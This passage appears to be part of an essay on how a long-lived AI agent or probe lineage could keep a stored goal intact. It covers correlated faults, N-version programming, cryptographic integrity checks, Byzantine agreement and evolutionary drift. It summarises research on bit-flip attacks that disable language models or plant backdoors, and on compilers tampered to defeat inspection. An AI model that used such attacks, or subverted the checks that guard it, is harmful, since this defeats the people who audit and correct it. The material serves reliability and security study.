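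For r copies, if latent faults are found immediately, the expected time to losing everything is

M × (αM/R)ʳ⁻¹,

where M is the average time between faults in one copy and R is the time needed to repair it. With the same disk and a 20-minute repair, each extra copy multiplies the expected time by about four million if faults are independent. At the lowest plausible α, it multiplies it by only ten.

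This formula treats correlation more mildly than the beta-factor model does, because each failure only makes the next more likely and no single event destroys every copy. For Finnveden's five sites, it puts the billion-year risk below 1% as long as each failure makes the next no more than about 2.3 times as likely. With ten sites, the risk stays below 1% even if each failure makes the next almost 70 times as likely. Adding copies therefore protects well against causes that spread from site to site and often stop on the way, such as overload after a neighbour's failure, but not against a bug in all the sites' software. Baker and colleagues admit that their single factor is a vast simplification and that people often consider modelling correlation a black art, so the formula is better for comparing designs than for predicting how long one will last.

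### Programs written separately

Because identical programs share their bugs, an agent could use N-version programming, which means commissioning several different programs for the same task and letting them vote. Redundant hardware works well against physical wear, which can affect parts independently, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that this doesn't imply redundancy works well against design mistakes.

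*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

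Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. The result was about 100 standard deviations from that expected number. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than the average. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 tests, and program 20, from California, failed on all of them too. Fewer than one shared failure would be expected by chance. A three-way vote that included both programs could have failed on all 323 tests.

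About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program, and the researchers thought the students had made the same mistakes because parts of the problem were hard. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, several students considered an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. This fault made each of their four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight tests. Programs based on the same misconception can therefore still fail mostly on different inputs if they differ enough in other ways.

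The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that it might not generalise, and that a larger number of versions might still achieve the required reliability. Some proponents of the method objected more strongly, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work. The evidence is strong enough to rule out independent failures as a default assumption, but it provides no value of β for use with other software.

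### Chips that compute wrongly

Large computing companies have since found processors that produce wrong results without reporting an error, a fault called silent data corruption. Facebook began investigating the problem in 2018, and *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that the company had identified hundreds of affected processors.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) report in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about 5,000 chips per million in Google's data centres had manufacturing defects that the makers' tests had missed, against an industry target of 100 to 500. Around 1,000 per million could silently corrupt data, which is a lower bound because the tests for this are incomplete. When Google tested known bad processors from two of its platforms, the median rate was one wrong output per 1,200 hours of checking, far higher than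 the rate of errors from radiation. For one widely used type of server, testing before deployment caught only 12% of the defective machines, and the company found the rest after they had gone into service.

These defective chips tend to repeat their errors, whereas many error-correction schemes assume that each fault is independent. Running a calculation three times on the same chip and taking a vote may therefore only confirm the wrong answer. Memory codes don't help either, since they accept whatever the chip writes. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that running a calculation on duplicate hardware improves reliability but adds a lot of overhead and still misses some silent errors. Checksums built into the calculation can catch such errors with less overhead.

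The danger to a stored goal depends on how the agent organises its repairs. If five sites each use their own randomly chosen processor, the chance that at least three are defective is about one in a hundred million. If one processor computes the repaired value and sends it to all five, the chance that it is defective is one in a thousand. Mitra and colleagues describe this kind of amplification in ordinary data centres, where one bad chip can corrupt work on other machines and damage to a security key can make data inaccessible.

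A vote between sites depends on how often two chips make the same mistake on the same input, which the count of defective chips doesn't measure. The defect rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 platforms. Differences in age and testing explain part of that variation, but it is still a modest reason not to buy every processor from the same product line.

### Diversity and its price

Adding identical copies can't remove a shared cause of failure, so the remaining defence is to make the copies less alike. Jones recommends components with different technologies and manufacturers, physical separation and shielding, and no shared power, control or location. Baker and colleagues add separate administrators, so that no single person's mistake can reach every replica. Each of these measures lowers β, but some shared causes will remain. For example, sites with nothing else in common still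 have to exchange data to repair each other.

Diverse code used to be too expensive for most purposes, because N versions cost roughly N times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have greatly reduced the cost, and that people are experimenting with many versions of one specification again. But if the same model writes every version, all of them could easily reflect the same misconceptions, as the students' programs did. Knight and Leveson doubted that chance alone would supply enough diversity. They suggested that software engineers copy hardware designers, who look for ways redundant parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent such failures.

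The specification is another shared cause of failure. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment that used specifications in three different languages, but one person had written all three, so they could all have contained the same misunderstanding of the task. A stored goal is also a specification, so if its author made an error, five independent programs that read it correctly will all reproduce that error.

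Separate implementations can also disagree when none is broken. In a predecessor of the Knight and Leveson experiment, programs that did equivalent calculations in a different order got slightly different results because of rounding, and some appeared to have failed. Knight and Leveson prevented this by giving all 27 students the same function for comparing numbers, which made the programs less diverse. The function's limited precision then contributed to the failures of the programs that compared cosines.

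With goals, the disagreements could be much larger than rounding errors. Two programs might give the same answers in every situation their designers tested but differ on whether a digital copy of a person counts as a person. If the goal lies in neural weights, two separately trained networks will have different numbers throughout, so people can compare their decisions but can't check one network against the other bit by bit. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes a majority vote among many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds, which should cancel out random drift, but it accepts that some of their disagreements might be impossible to resolve. A vote would still produce an answer in those cases, but the answer would depend on which systems the institution had happened to build, and the goal's author might have rejected it.

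Engineers have often dealt with disagreement by choosing a safe default. When two programs on the Swedish railways gave different results, the signals turned red. The Airbus A310 disconnected its computer control of the slats and flaps, and the crew could land without it. An agent could postpone any action on which its interpreters disagreed. This works if waiting is harmless, but waiting might defeat a goal such as preventing a war.

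Diversity has much smaller drawbacks in the machinery that only stores the record. Any two correct decoders must return exactly the same bits, so an agent can use different storage media, decoders and repair programs, and treat every mismatch as a fault, without letting the wording of the goal vary. Programs that interpret the goal have no such exact standard, so the agent has to choose between identical interpreters, which could all make the same mistake, and different ones, which could disagree about what it should do.

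## Tampering by an outside party

Error-correcting codes work against random damage because independent errors rarely cluster. With Finnveden's five copies of each bit, the chance that three flip on the same day is about 3.4 × 10⁻³², but an intruder with write access can change three copies deliberately. At the next daily reset, the repair program will overwrite the two correct copies with the intruder's value.

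Adding more copies does little to stop an intruder. Going from five copies to seven makes uncorrected random errors far rarer, but the intruder only has to overwrite four copies instead of three. More efficient codes, such as Hamming codes, have the same weakness. The rule for computing the check bits is public, so an intruder who changes a data bit can change the check bits to match, which takes as few as three flips in a seven-bit block. Two of those three flips are enough, because they leave the block one flip away from the new codeword, and the decoder then makes the third flip as a correction.

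### Random and chosen flips in neural weights

Experiments on neural networks show how much more damage an adversary can do than chance. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) tested an image classifier whose weights took up 93 million bits. Flipping 13 chosen bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 categories. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. There are about 10⁹⁴ ways to pick 13 bits out of 93 million, and although many other sets would presumably do as much damage, they must be a tiny share of the total.

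Language models can be just as fragile. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) reduced the accuracy of a version of Qwen3 from 78% to 0% by flipping two chosen bits. Up to 100,000 random flips did not consistently lower accuracy in many of the image classifiers they tested, though results from image classifiers and language models are not quite comparable. *SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping one chosen bit reduced the accuracy of several language models to nearly zero.

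The weakness varies a lot between models. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, compared five methods of picking bits to flip, using 64 bits from each. In Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 bits picked by the most damaging method each removed at least half of the model's accuracy when flipped. The same method found no such bit in Gemma-2-2B, and the most successful of the other methods found three. Bits chosen in a public language model also did damage when flipped at the same positions in image-and-text models that other people had built on it. Models that reuse the same weights therefore share this weakness.

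Random flips in language models are usually mild. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) put one random fault at a time into three models and found that average accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 on tasks such as writing code. However, an average can hide rare disasters. In 500 trials for *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) randomly flipped three in every 10,000 weight bits of a small language model. Most trials left the model near normal, but 26 wrecked it, and Liu and Chen traced some of the collapses to a single bit. Random flips can evidently hit a critical bit if there are enough of them. Regular repair would prevent this, since at Finnveden's flip rate a memory would have to go unrepaired for about 55,000 years to reach the error rate in these trials.

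All of these experiments measured competence. Someone who wants to give an agent a new goal is unlikely to produce a model that gets every question wrong, and such a failure is easy to notice. Liu and Chen cite a subtler attack, closer to tampering with a goal, that used one flip to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the attacker supplies a trigger. Tests of behaviour could easily miss this, so the agent needs a way to check the record directly.

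### Detecting a change

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long, and nobody can feasibly find a different file that produces the same string. Ordinary checksums lack this property because they were designed to detect random errors. Anyone can alter a file and then adjust a few other bits to restore the original checksum. With a 256-bit cryptographic hash, changing one bit of a petabyte file changes about half the bits of the result, and a substitute file has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of matching.

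The agent computes the hash when it first stores its goal, keeps it as a reference, and later recomputes the hash to compare with it. This works only if the reference is safe, since an intruder who can overwrite both the goal and the reference can make them match. But a 32-byte hash is much easier to protect than a petabyte-sized goal. The agent could put the hash in hardware that nobody can rewrite, or give copies to many other parties. It would also have to replace the reference every time it made a legitimate change to the goal, which is awkward if the goal lies in weights that change as the agent learns.

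An attacker who helps to write the goal has an easier task, because they could prepare two versions with the same hash, a harmless one for the founders to approve and a harmful one to swap in later. Finding any two files with the same 256-bit hash takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, compared with 2²⁵⁶ to match the hash of a given file. Researchers produced matching pairs for two widely used hash functions, MD5 in 2004 and SHA-1 in 2017.

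A hash can detect a change to the stored goal, but the agent needs an intact copy to undo it. An intruder who reaches every copy can therefore destroy the goal, even if the agent would reject any replacement.

### Proving where a record came from

A site that receives a goal, or an update to one, must verify who sent it. A message authentication code is a short tag computed from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag with the same key and checks that the two match. Anyone who can check a tag can therefore also forge one, so if a thousand probes share a key, an attacker who captures any one of them can forge messages to the rest.

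Digital signatures avoid this by using two keys. The signer makes the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A probe then doesn't need to store a secret key, but it does need the right public key. An intruder who replaces that public key with their own can sign a new goal, and the probe will accept it.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that a change is wise, since a key holder may sign a bad one. Nor does it prove that the change is the latest. If the founders signed a first draft and later corrected it, an intruder could restore the draft, and its signature would still be valid. Version numbers help if the agent remembers the highest one it has accepted.

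If the goal is never supposed to change, the founders could sign it once and destroy the private key, so that no one could steal or misuse it. But they could not then correct a mistake, or sign the goal again when the method of signing became weak.

### Agreement when some sites lie

Suppose several sites exchange messages to decide which version of a goal is genuine, and an intruder controls some of them. A captured site can send contradictory messages to different neighbours. Agreement requires all honest sites to settle on the same value, and if the site that sent the value is honest, they must settle on what it sent. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that without signatures, it takes at least 3f + 1 sites to guarantee agreement when up to f of them are captured. They later retold the problem as a story about generals of a Byzantine army, which is why it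 is called Byzantine agreement.

Three sites are too few to tolerate one traitor. Suppose A tells B and C whether to keep or replace the stored goal, and B and C then compare what they heard. B hears "keep" from A, but C reports hearing "replace". Either C is lying or A gave two different orders, and B can't tell which. If A is honest, B must keep the goal, so B has to follow A whenever this happens. By the same reasoning, C must follow A when C hears "replace" from A and B reports "keep". But if A is the traitor and gave two different orders, B keeps the goal and C replaces it.

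A fourth site, D, solves the problem. A sends its order to B, C and D, and each of them passes on what it received to the other two. Each then takes the majority of its three reports. If D is the traitor, B receives the true order from both A and C, which outvotes D's false report, and C likewise receives the true order from A and B. If A is the traitor, B, C and D are honest and pass on exactly what they received, so they all have the same three reports and reach the same majority.

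With signed orders, three sites are enough. C could not invent an order from A, because the order would lack A's signature, and two conflicting orders with A's signature would prove that A was the traitor.

Tolerating ten traitors without signatures takes 31 sites. With f traitors, agreement also takes f + 1 rounds of messages in the worst case. Even the four-site version needs two rounds, which would take eight years if the sites were four light years apart. The sites can also agree on the wrong answer. If A is the traitor and tells everyone to replace the goal, the honest sites will all do so unless they compare the order with copies or hashes of their own.

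### An archive that votes

Libraries have tried something similar with academic journals. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) describes a system in which each library keeps its own copies and checks them against other libraries' copies. About 50 libraries had been testing an early version of LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") since 1999. The designers assumed a strong adversary because journals contain information that powerful people might want to change or suppress.

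*Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* describes a network in which each library's computer asks a random sample of the others to vote on a document about every three months. It sends them a new random number, and each voter hashes that number together with its own copy. Because the number is new, a voter can't reuse an old hash after losing or changing the file. If the votes overwhelmingly match the copy held by the computer that called the vote, nothing happens. If they overwhelmingly disagree, that computer fetches a replacement from one of the voters that disagreed and counts again. Random damage almost never splits the vote, so a split suggests an attack and raises an alarm for a human to investigate.

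The archive system designed by Maniatis and colleagues is deliberately slow. Both sides must do a provable amount of computation for each vote, and each library calls polls at its own pace, so an attacker with thousands of computers can't speed up the process. This slowness is acceptable because an archive never needs to change quickly, and neither does a stored goal.

In their simulations, the system held out for decades against an adversary with unlimited sustained effort. Even when a software flaw gave the adversary a third of the computers at once, further effort raised the chance of a reader getting a damaged copy by at most another 3.5%. That is a good result for a library, but it is much weaker evidence that a stored goal would survive a million years. The alarms are also useful only if someone can investigate them, and an agent alone between stars would have to do that itself.

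### Trusting the tools that do the checking

All these checks are programs, and an intruder can alter them instead of the record. Reading a check's source code may not reveal the change. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson's example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. His compiler recognises when it is translating the login program and adds a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see this, so he added a second trick that inserts both tricks into the output whenever the compiler translates a compiler. After building this version once, the attacker can restore the clean source. From then on, anyone who translates the clean source with the tampered compiler gets another tampered compiler, and no source code contains a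 trace of the attack. Inspecting the machine instructions requires other programs, which the attacker may also have altered.

A replicator is vulnerable to the same attack. In von Neumann's design, the constructor builds each child's constructor from the blueprint. A tampered constructor could add its own alteration to every constructor it built while the copier passed on a perfect copy of the blueprint, so comparing blueprints would never reveal the tampering.

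Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answers Thompson by testing a suspect compiler (A) using its source code (S) and a second, unrelated compiler (T).

1. T translates S, which produces a new compiler, X. It contains different machine instructions from A, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave as S specifies.
2. X translates S again, which produces Y.
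3. The tester compares Y with A, bit by bit.

If A is a faithful translation of S, made by A itself, then X and A translate by the same rules, so Y and A must be identical. If A contains Thompson's tricks, Y and A will differ unless T contains matching tricks. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the test on four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC and a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted.

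The test needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. It shows only that a program matches its source, so a backdoor written openly in the source would pass. Within those limits, it is a strong reply. T doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, only free of the same trap, and a cautious tester can repeat the test with other compilers. Separately written programs can disagree even when neither is broken, but the test avoids this problem because only one string of bits counts as correct.

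The regress of trust doesn't end, but an attacker now has to corrupt several unrelated tools in matching ways. A long-lived agent may find it hard to obtain such tools. If every compiler and constructor in a lineage descends from one ancestor, none can serve as T for the others.

### Keys leak

Maniatis and colleagues made "No long-term secrets" one of their design principles. They point out that a site can't check a secret for damage by openly comparing it with other copies, that secrets tend to leak over time, and that recovering from a leak is extremely difficult.

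The risk that a key leaks becomes much greater over long periods. If a key has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking each year, which would be excellent by present standards, the chance that it stays secret for a million years is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. To keep the risk over that time below 1%, the annual chance would have to be below one in 100 million. A leak also can't be repaired the way a flipped bit can, because the thief still knows the key.

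The best defence is probably to split the key. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, several sites each hold a share, and any group below a chosen size learns nothing from its shares. The sites can also replace their shares regularly without changing the key, which makes stolen shares useless unless the thief gets enough of them between two replacements. Replacing shares protects secrecy in roughly the way that scrubbing protects stored bits, and both rely on the sites not failing together.

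### Mathematical assumptions fail

Signatures can also fail without any leak. RSA, which dates from 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. That year, one of its inventors estimated that factoring a particular 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years, but volunteers factored it in 1994.

Keys of 1024 bits, or about 309 digits, were a common choice around 2000. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November 2026, AI agents working with cryptographers made it easier to forge signatures that use these keys and found an easier way to factor the keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. A founder who signed a goal with a 1024-bit key in 2000 would have made a reasonable choice, but the protection would have weakened within a generation.

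Two record factorisations came earlier in the same year. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher factored an 896-bit number using the company's Claude model and idle graphics processors. Scientific American notes that anyone can confirm such a result by division. But an attacker has no reason to publish one, so an agent might keep trusting a broken signature method for a long time.

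Newer methods are not necessarily safer. HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working largely on its own, found a weakness in it after about 60 hours. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the attack cut the work of recovering a key in the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million, and that HAWK's designers withdrew it. Anthropic describes the attack as halving the effective key size.

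Anthropic reported the HAWK result in July 2026, and more such findings followed about four months later. Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) describes a theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two newer encryption standards. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) quotes a 2 December statement by US agencies that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) carried a joint statement by the two companies that they would move their own systems to newer methods by the middle of 2027. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that they saw no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption.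 Still, even if each method lasted 50 years, which would be a long time for one, protecting a goal for a million years would take 20,000 successive methods.

### Renewing a signature before it breaks

Protecting a goal from tampering is easier than keeping a secret. According to ABC News, adversaries of the United States are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and nothing can protect those data once the encryption fails. A signature only has to remain secure until the agent replaces it. While the old method is still secure, the agent checks the old signature, then uses a newer method to sign the goal and the old signature together. If the old method is broken later, the agent can still use the new signature to detect tampering.

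The chain has to be unbroken, so the agent must stay awake, keep up with advances in mathematics and act in time. A probe that spent 10,000 years dormant might wake to find that its rivals could forge its founders' signature. Each renewal also writes to the protected record, which gives an intruder a chance to interfere.

The agent can reduce the number of renewals by choosing methods that assume less. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks AI code-breaking has arrived at a good moment because the world is already changing its cryptographic methods. Green makes an exception for the possibility that every hard problem turns out to be breakable, or that we live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world where some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse but public-key encryption is impossible. A stored goal could still be protected fairly well in Minicrypt, because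 hashes, authentication codes and even signatures need only such one-way functions.

Lamport's 1979 signature scheme can be used to detect tampering with a stored goal. For each bit of the goal's hash, the signer picks two random numbers and publishes the result of applying a one-way function to each. To sign, the signer reveals one number from each pair, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. To sign a different hash, a forger would need some of the unrevealed numbers, and could get them only by reversing the function. Each set of numbers can be used for only one signature, which is enough for a goal that never changes.

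### Authentication without computational assumptions

Some authentication codes stay secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, the goal is a number m, smaller than a large prime p. Two sites share a secret key made of two random numbers, a and b, each below p. The tag is

t = a·m + b (mod p).

Someone who sees m and t learns nothing about a, because for every possible a, exactly one b produces that tag. The correct tag for a different goal m′ is t + a(m′ − m), which takes each of the p possible values for exactly one a. The forger can therefore do no better than guess, with a 1/p chance of being right.

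For a longer goal, the sites cut it into n blocks and use

t = m₁a + m₂a² + … + mₙaⁿ + b (mod p).

A forger's chance of success is now at most n/p. For a petabyte and a 128-bit prime, this bound is about 2 × 10⁻²⁵. A forger who made one attempt every second for a billion years would have about a six in a billion chance of ever succeeding.

No advance in mathematics or computing can change these figures, but they depend on the key staying secret and on the sites using a fresh b for each new record. Any site that can check the tag can also forge it. An agent that adopts this method no longer relies on a mathematical assumption, but it must keep the kind of long-term secret that Maniatis and colleagues wanted to avoid.

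| Method | Needs a long-term secret | Needs an unproved mathematical assumption | Also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | No | Yes | A reference hash that no intruder can overwrite |
| Signature, with the private key destroyed | No | Yes | A genuine public key |
| Authentication code of the usual kind | Yes | Yes | Trust in every site that holds the key |
| Authentication code with unconditional security | Yes | No | Trust in every site that holds the key, and fresh random numbers |
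| Peer voting, as in LOCKSS | No | Yes | Mostly honest peers, and someone to answer alarms |
| Byzantine agreement without signatures | No | No | More than two-thirds honest sites, and links that identify the sender |

Byzantine agreement without signatures looks the most durable, since it requires neither secrecy nor unproved mathematics. But it can fail once an intruder controls a third of the sites, so the sites need to differ from one another. If they all run the same software, a single bug can let an intruder capture all of them at once, and a network of 31 sites then protects the goal no better than a single computer would.

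## Competing replicators and selection among copies

A lineage can lose its goal without any intruder. Suppose a few probes carry a different goal that leads them to build slightly more offspring than the others. The original goal then becomes rarer with each generation, even if every remaining record of it is perfect.

### The Price equation

George Price, a population geneticist, found an equation that divides any change in a population's average into two parts. Let z be some trait of each copy, and let f be its fitness, meaning the rate at which it reproduces. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the equation in this form:

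change in z̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ qₙ(z′ₙ − zₙ)

Here z̄ and f̄ are population averages, qₙ is the share of the next generation whose parents are of type n, and z′ₙ is the average trait of type n's offspring. The first term is selection, which is positive if copies with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The second is transmission, the average difference between offspring and their parents.

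For a stored goal, z can be 1 for copies with the original goal and 0 for all others, so that z̄ is the original's share of the population. Suppose that share is one half, the other copies have 1% more offspring, and one in 1,000 offspring of original-goal parents fails to inherit the goal. In one generation, selection lowers that share by 0.25 percentage points and transmission by another 0.05.

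Error correction makes the random part of transmission practically zero. It also gives selection less to act on, because the covariance between goal and fitness is zero if every copy has the same goal. But once a fitter variant exists, accurate copying helps it spread. Harris shows that when offspring are identical to their parents, mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean, until only the fittest variants remain.

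Directed change, such as a parent revising its goal before passing it on, stays in the transmission term, because error correction doesn't undo it.

### How long a small advantage takes

If mutants have 1% more offspring than the originals, the ratio of mutants to originals grows by a factor of 1.01 per generation. Starting from one in a trillion, the mutants equal the originals in number after about 2,800 generations, when 1.01ⁿ = 10¹². For the first 2,300 generations they make up less than 1% of the population, so a lineage that sampled only a few of its members could easily miss them.

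| Advantage per generation | Generations from one in a trillion to parity | Time, at 1,000 years per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 290 | 290,000 years |
| 1% | 2,800 | 2.8 million years |
| 0.1% | 28,000 | 28 million years |
| One in a million | 28 million | 28 billion years |
| One in a billion | 28 billion | 28 trillion years |

Estimates of how many generations it would take to settle the galaxy differ widely. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* estimates that it would take about 100 billion replications, one for each star. A population that doubled every generation would reach that number in 37 generations. Over that time, a 1% advantage per generation would increase the mutants' share by less than half of its starting value.

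Distance makes the true number larger. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) calculates that probes starting near the centre and travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could settle the whole galaxy in about 500,000 years, if they spent little time building successors. The furthest sites would be about 50,000 light years away, so if each probe travelled five light years before reproducing, reaching them would take 10,000 generations, more than enough for the 1% mutants to win. If each travelled 100 light years, it would take only 500 generations, and the mutants would still be only about one in seven billion of the probes. Longer jumps are therefore a simple defence, although a probe would have to survive each jump without help from its neighbours.

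These figures assume that all the copies compete with one another. A mutant on one side of the galaxy can't displace probes on the other side until its descendants get there, so the real process would be slower and patchier.

Reproduction also continues after settlement, because machines wear out. If they were replaced every 1,000 years, a million generations would pass in a billion years. If each machine builds exactly one successor and then shuts down, every type keeps its share and there is no selection. Selection begins when some machines leave several successors and others leave none, for instance because a working machine takes over a failed neighbour's site.

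### Why precise replicators might hardly evolve

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that machines built with atomic precision would evolve very little. He is replying to Perry Metzger, who compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravitation, since selection follows wherever competitors with limited resources can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky objects that this shows there is some selection pressure, but not how much. Corporations compete, die and produce spin-offs, but a corporation's great-great-grandchild resembles it so little that the effects of selection can't build up.

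Nanodevices would have the opposite problem, because they would copy themselves too accurately for selection to have much effect. The selection term is a covariance, so it depends on how much the copies differ as well as on how closely those differences correlate with reproduction. If all the copies are nearly identical, the term is tiny. Yudkowsky cites a proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt each device's instructions so that flipping one bit would scramble all of them, leaving a mutant with no working instructions.

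The nanodevices would also go through few generations. A population that keeps doubling soon runs out of atoms, after which new devices can appear only as old ones break down. Yudkowsky suggests that if nanodevices consumed the whole Earth, less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died. A later summary of the essay lists the requirements for strong cumulative selection: large differences in a trait and in fitness, a close correlation between them that lasts for many generations, accurate inheritance, new sources of variation, and frequent births.

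The point about variation is the strongest, because designers can control how much variation there is. The point about turnover assumes extremely durable devices, but present computing hardware lasts five years. Yudkowsky's conclusion also doesn't establish that a stored goal is safe. His conditions are for complex adaptations, which need many useful mutations in sequence, but a single mutation can be enough to remove a goal. If a lineage spends 1% of its resources on an aim other than copying itself, a mutant that drops the aim immediately gains an advantage of roughly 1%.

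Chance offers some protection here. Yudkowsky gives the standard result that a new mutation's probability of taking over is about twice its advantage, so a mutation with a 1% advantage would die out about 98% of the time. But if a lineage produced 100 such mutants over its history, two of them would succeed on average.

### Blueprints that refuse to build mutants

Freitas and Merkle reach a similar position for engineering reasons. Evolution needs multiplication, heredity and variability. A manufacturing system needs only the first two, so they recommend removing the third. Their main tool is a checksum that works as an activation key. If the blueprint doesn't match it, construction stops, or the machine marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. (A cryptographic hash could do the same job and would also catch deliberate edits.) They also advise against anything like sex between replicators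 or letting different kinds of replicator exchange genetic information.

Freitas and Merkle also want designs to be brittle, so that small changes reliably break them. They quote Yudkowsky's observation that human designs already tend to be brittle. Every living organism descends from a long series of ancestors that each still worked after a small change, so small changes to the organism often leave it working too. An engineer can go directly to a design even if no slight variation of it would work.

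Brittleness is a disadvantage when copying is inaccurate. Harris describes an effect called survival of the flattest, which experiments on viruses have confirmed. At high mutation rates, a type that reproduces fairly well and tolerates errors can outcompete one that reproduces faster but has mostly defective offspring. A probe with a checksum tolerates no errors, so it loses every offspring whose blueprint contains an uncorrected one. But if that happens to only one offspring in a billion, a tolerant rival gains at most one part in a billion per generation. If the rival started as one probe in a trillion, it would need about 28 billion generations to catch up.

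### Errors that bypass the blueprint

A checksum covers only the blueprint, and some errors spread without being in it. Prions, for example, are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way, with no change to any DNA. Yudkowsky imagines a robot arm that fails to pick up one carbon atom while building another arm, which causes the new arm to make the same mistake when it builds the next. Freitas and Merkle quote Phoenix, who calls this kind of inherited construction error "physical mutation". The blueprint stays intact in every generation, so the checksum always passes.

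Yudkowsky doubts that such errors would affect reproduction much. In the essay's example, a normal device copies itself every 1,000 seconds and one with a lucky defect does so every 999.99999 seconds, an advantage of one in 100 million. The defect would need about 2.8 billion generations to go from one in a trillion to parity, but that is only about 88,000 years. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends much more on the devices running out of material and stopping than on the advantage being small.

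Most defects of this kind would affect an arm or a lever, not a goal. A defect in the machinery that computes the checksum is more dangerous. If a faulty checker accepts every blueprint and passes the fault on to its offspring's checkers, ordinary mutations in the blueprint will go undetected from then on. Thompson's compiler attack did something like this deliberately.

Wheeler's answer to Thompson suggests a defence in which equipment from an unrelated line of manufacture inspects each new machine. A lineage with only one ancestor has no such equipment, but it could measure its parts against something that no assembly error can alter, such as the wavelength of light that a particular atom emits. This check would still depend on the measuring instrument being accurate.

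### Parts that spread at the expense of the whole

Some people in online discussions argue that mutation will persist even where near-perfect copying is possible, because a replicator consists of smaller parts, and some changes would make a part more common whether or not they help the whole. Selection favours those changes, and over time it could erode whatever constrained the parts.

Biology has many examples. Transposons are stretches of DNA that move or copy themselves to new places in the genome. Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, report that sequences from transposons and similar elements make up at least half of the DNA in vertebrates and up to 90% in plants. In cancer, cells that divide too often spread through the body that keeps them alive.

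Koonin and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that parasites are inevitable. They imagine a replicator that encodes its own copying machinery and carries a tag by which that machinery recognises what to copy. A mutant that loses some of the code for the machinery but keeps the tag can still be copied by its neighbours' machinery, and it is copied faster because it is shorter. *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts* (Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues, 2018) models a minimal mutation of this kind, which leaves a genome unable to make the copying machinery but still able to recruit it.

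The only complete protection in the thought experiment is a tag that includes the whole sequence, essentially a checksummed blueprint, so that any missing part prevents copying. Koonin and colleagues argue that this protection can't last because checking takes energy and brings no benefit while there are no parasites. Variants that check less will therefore outcompete those that check everything, and parasites can return. They point out that microbes lose their defence genes significantly more often than most other genes.

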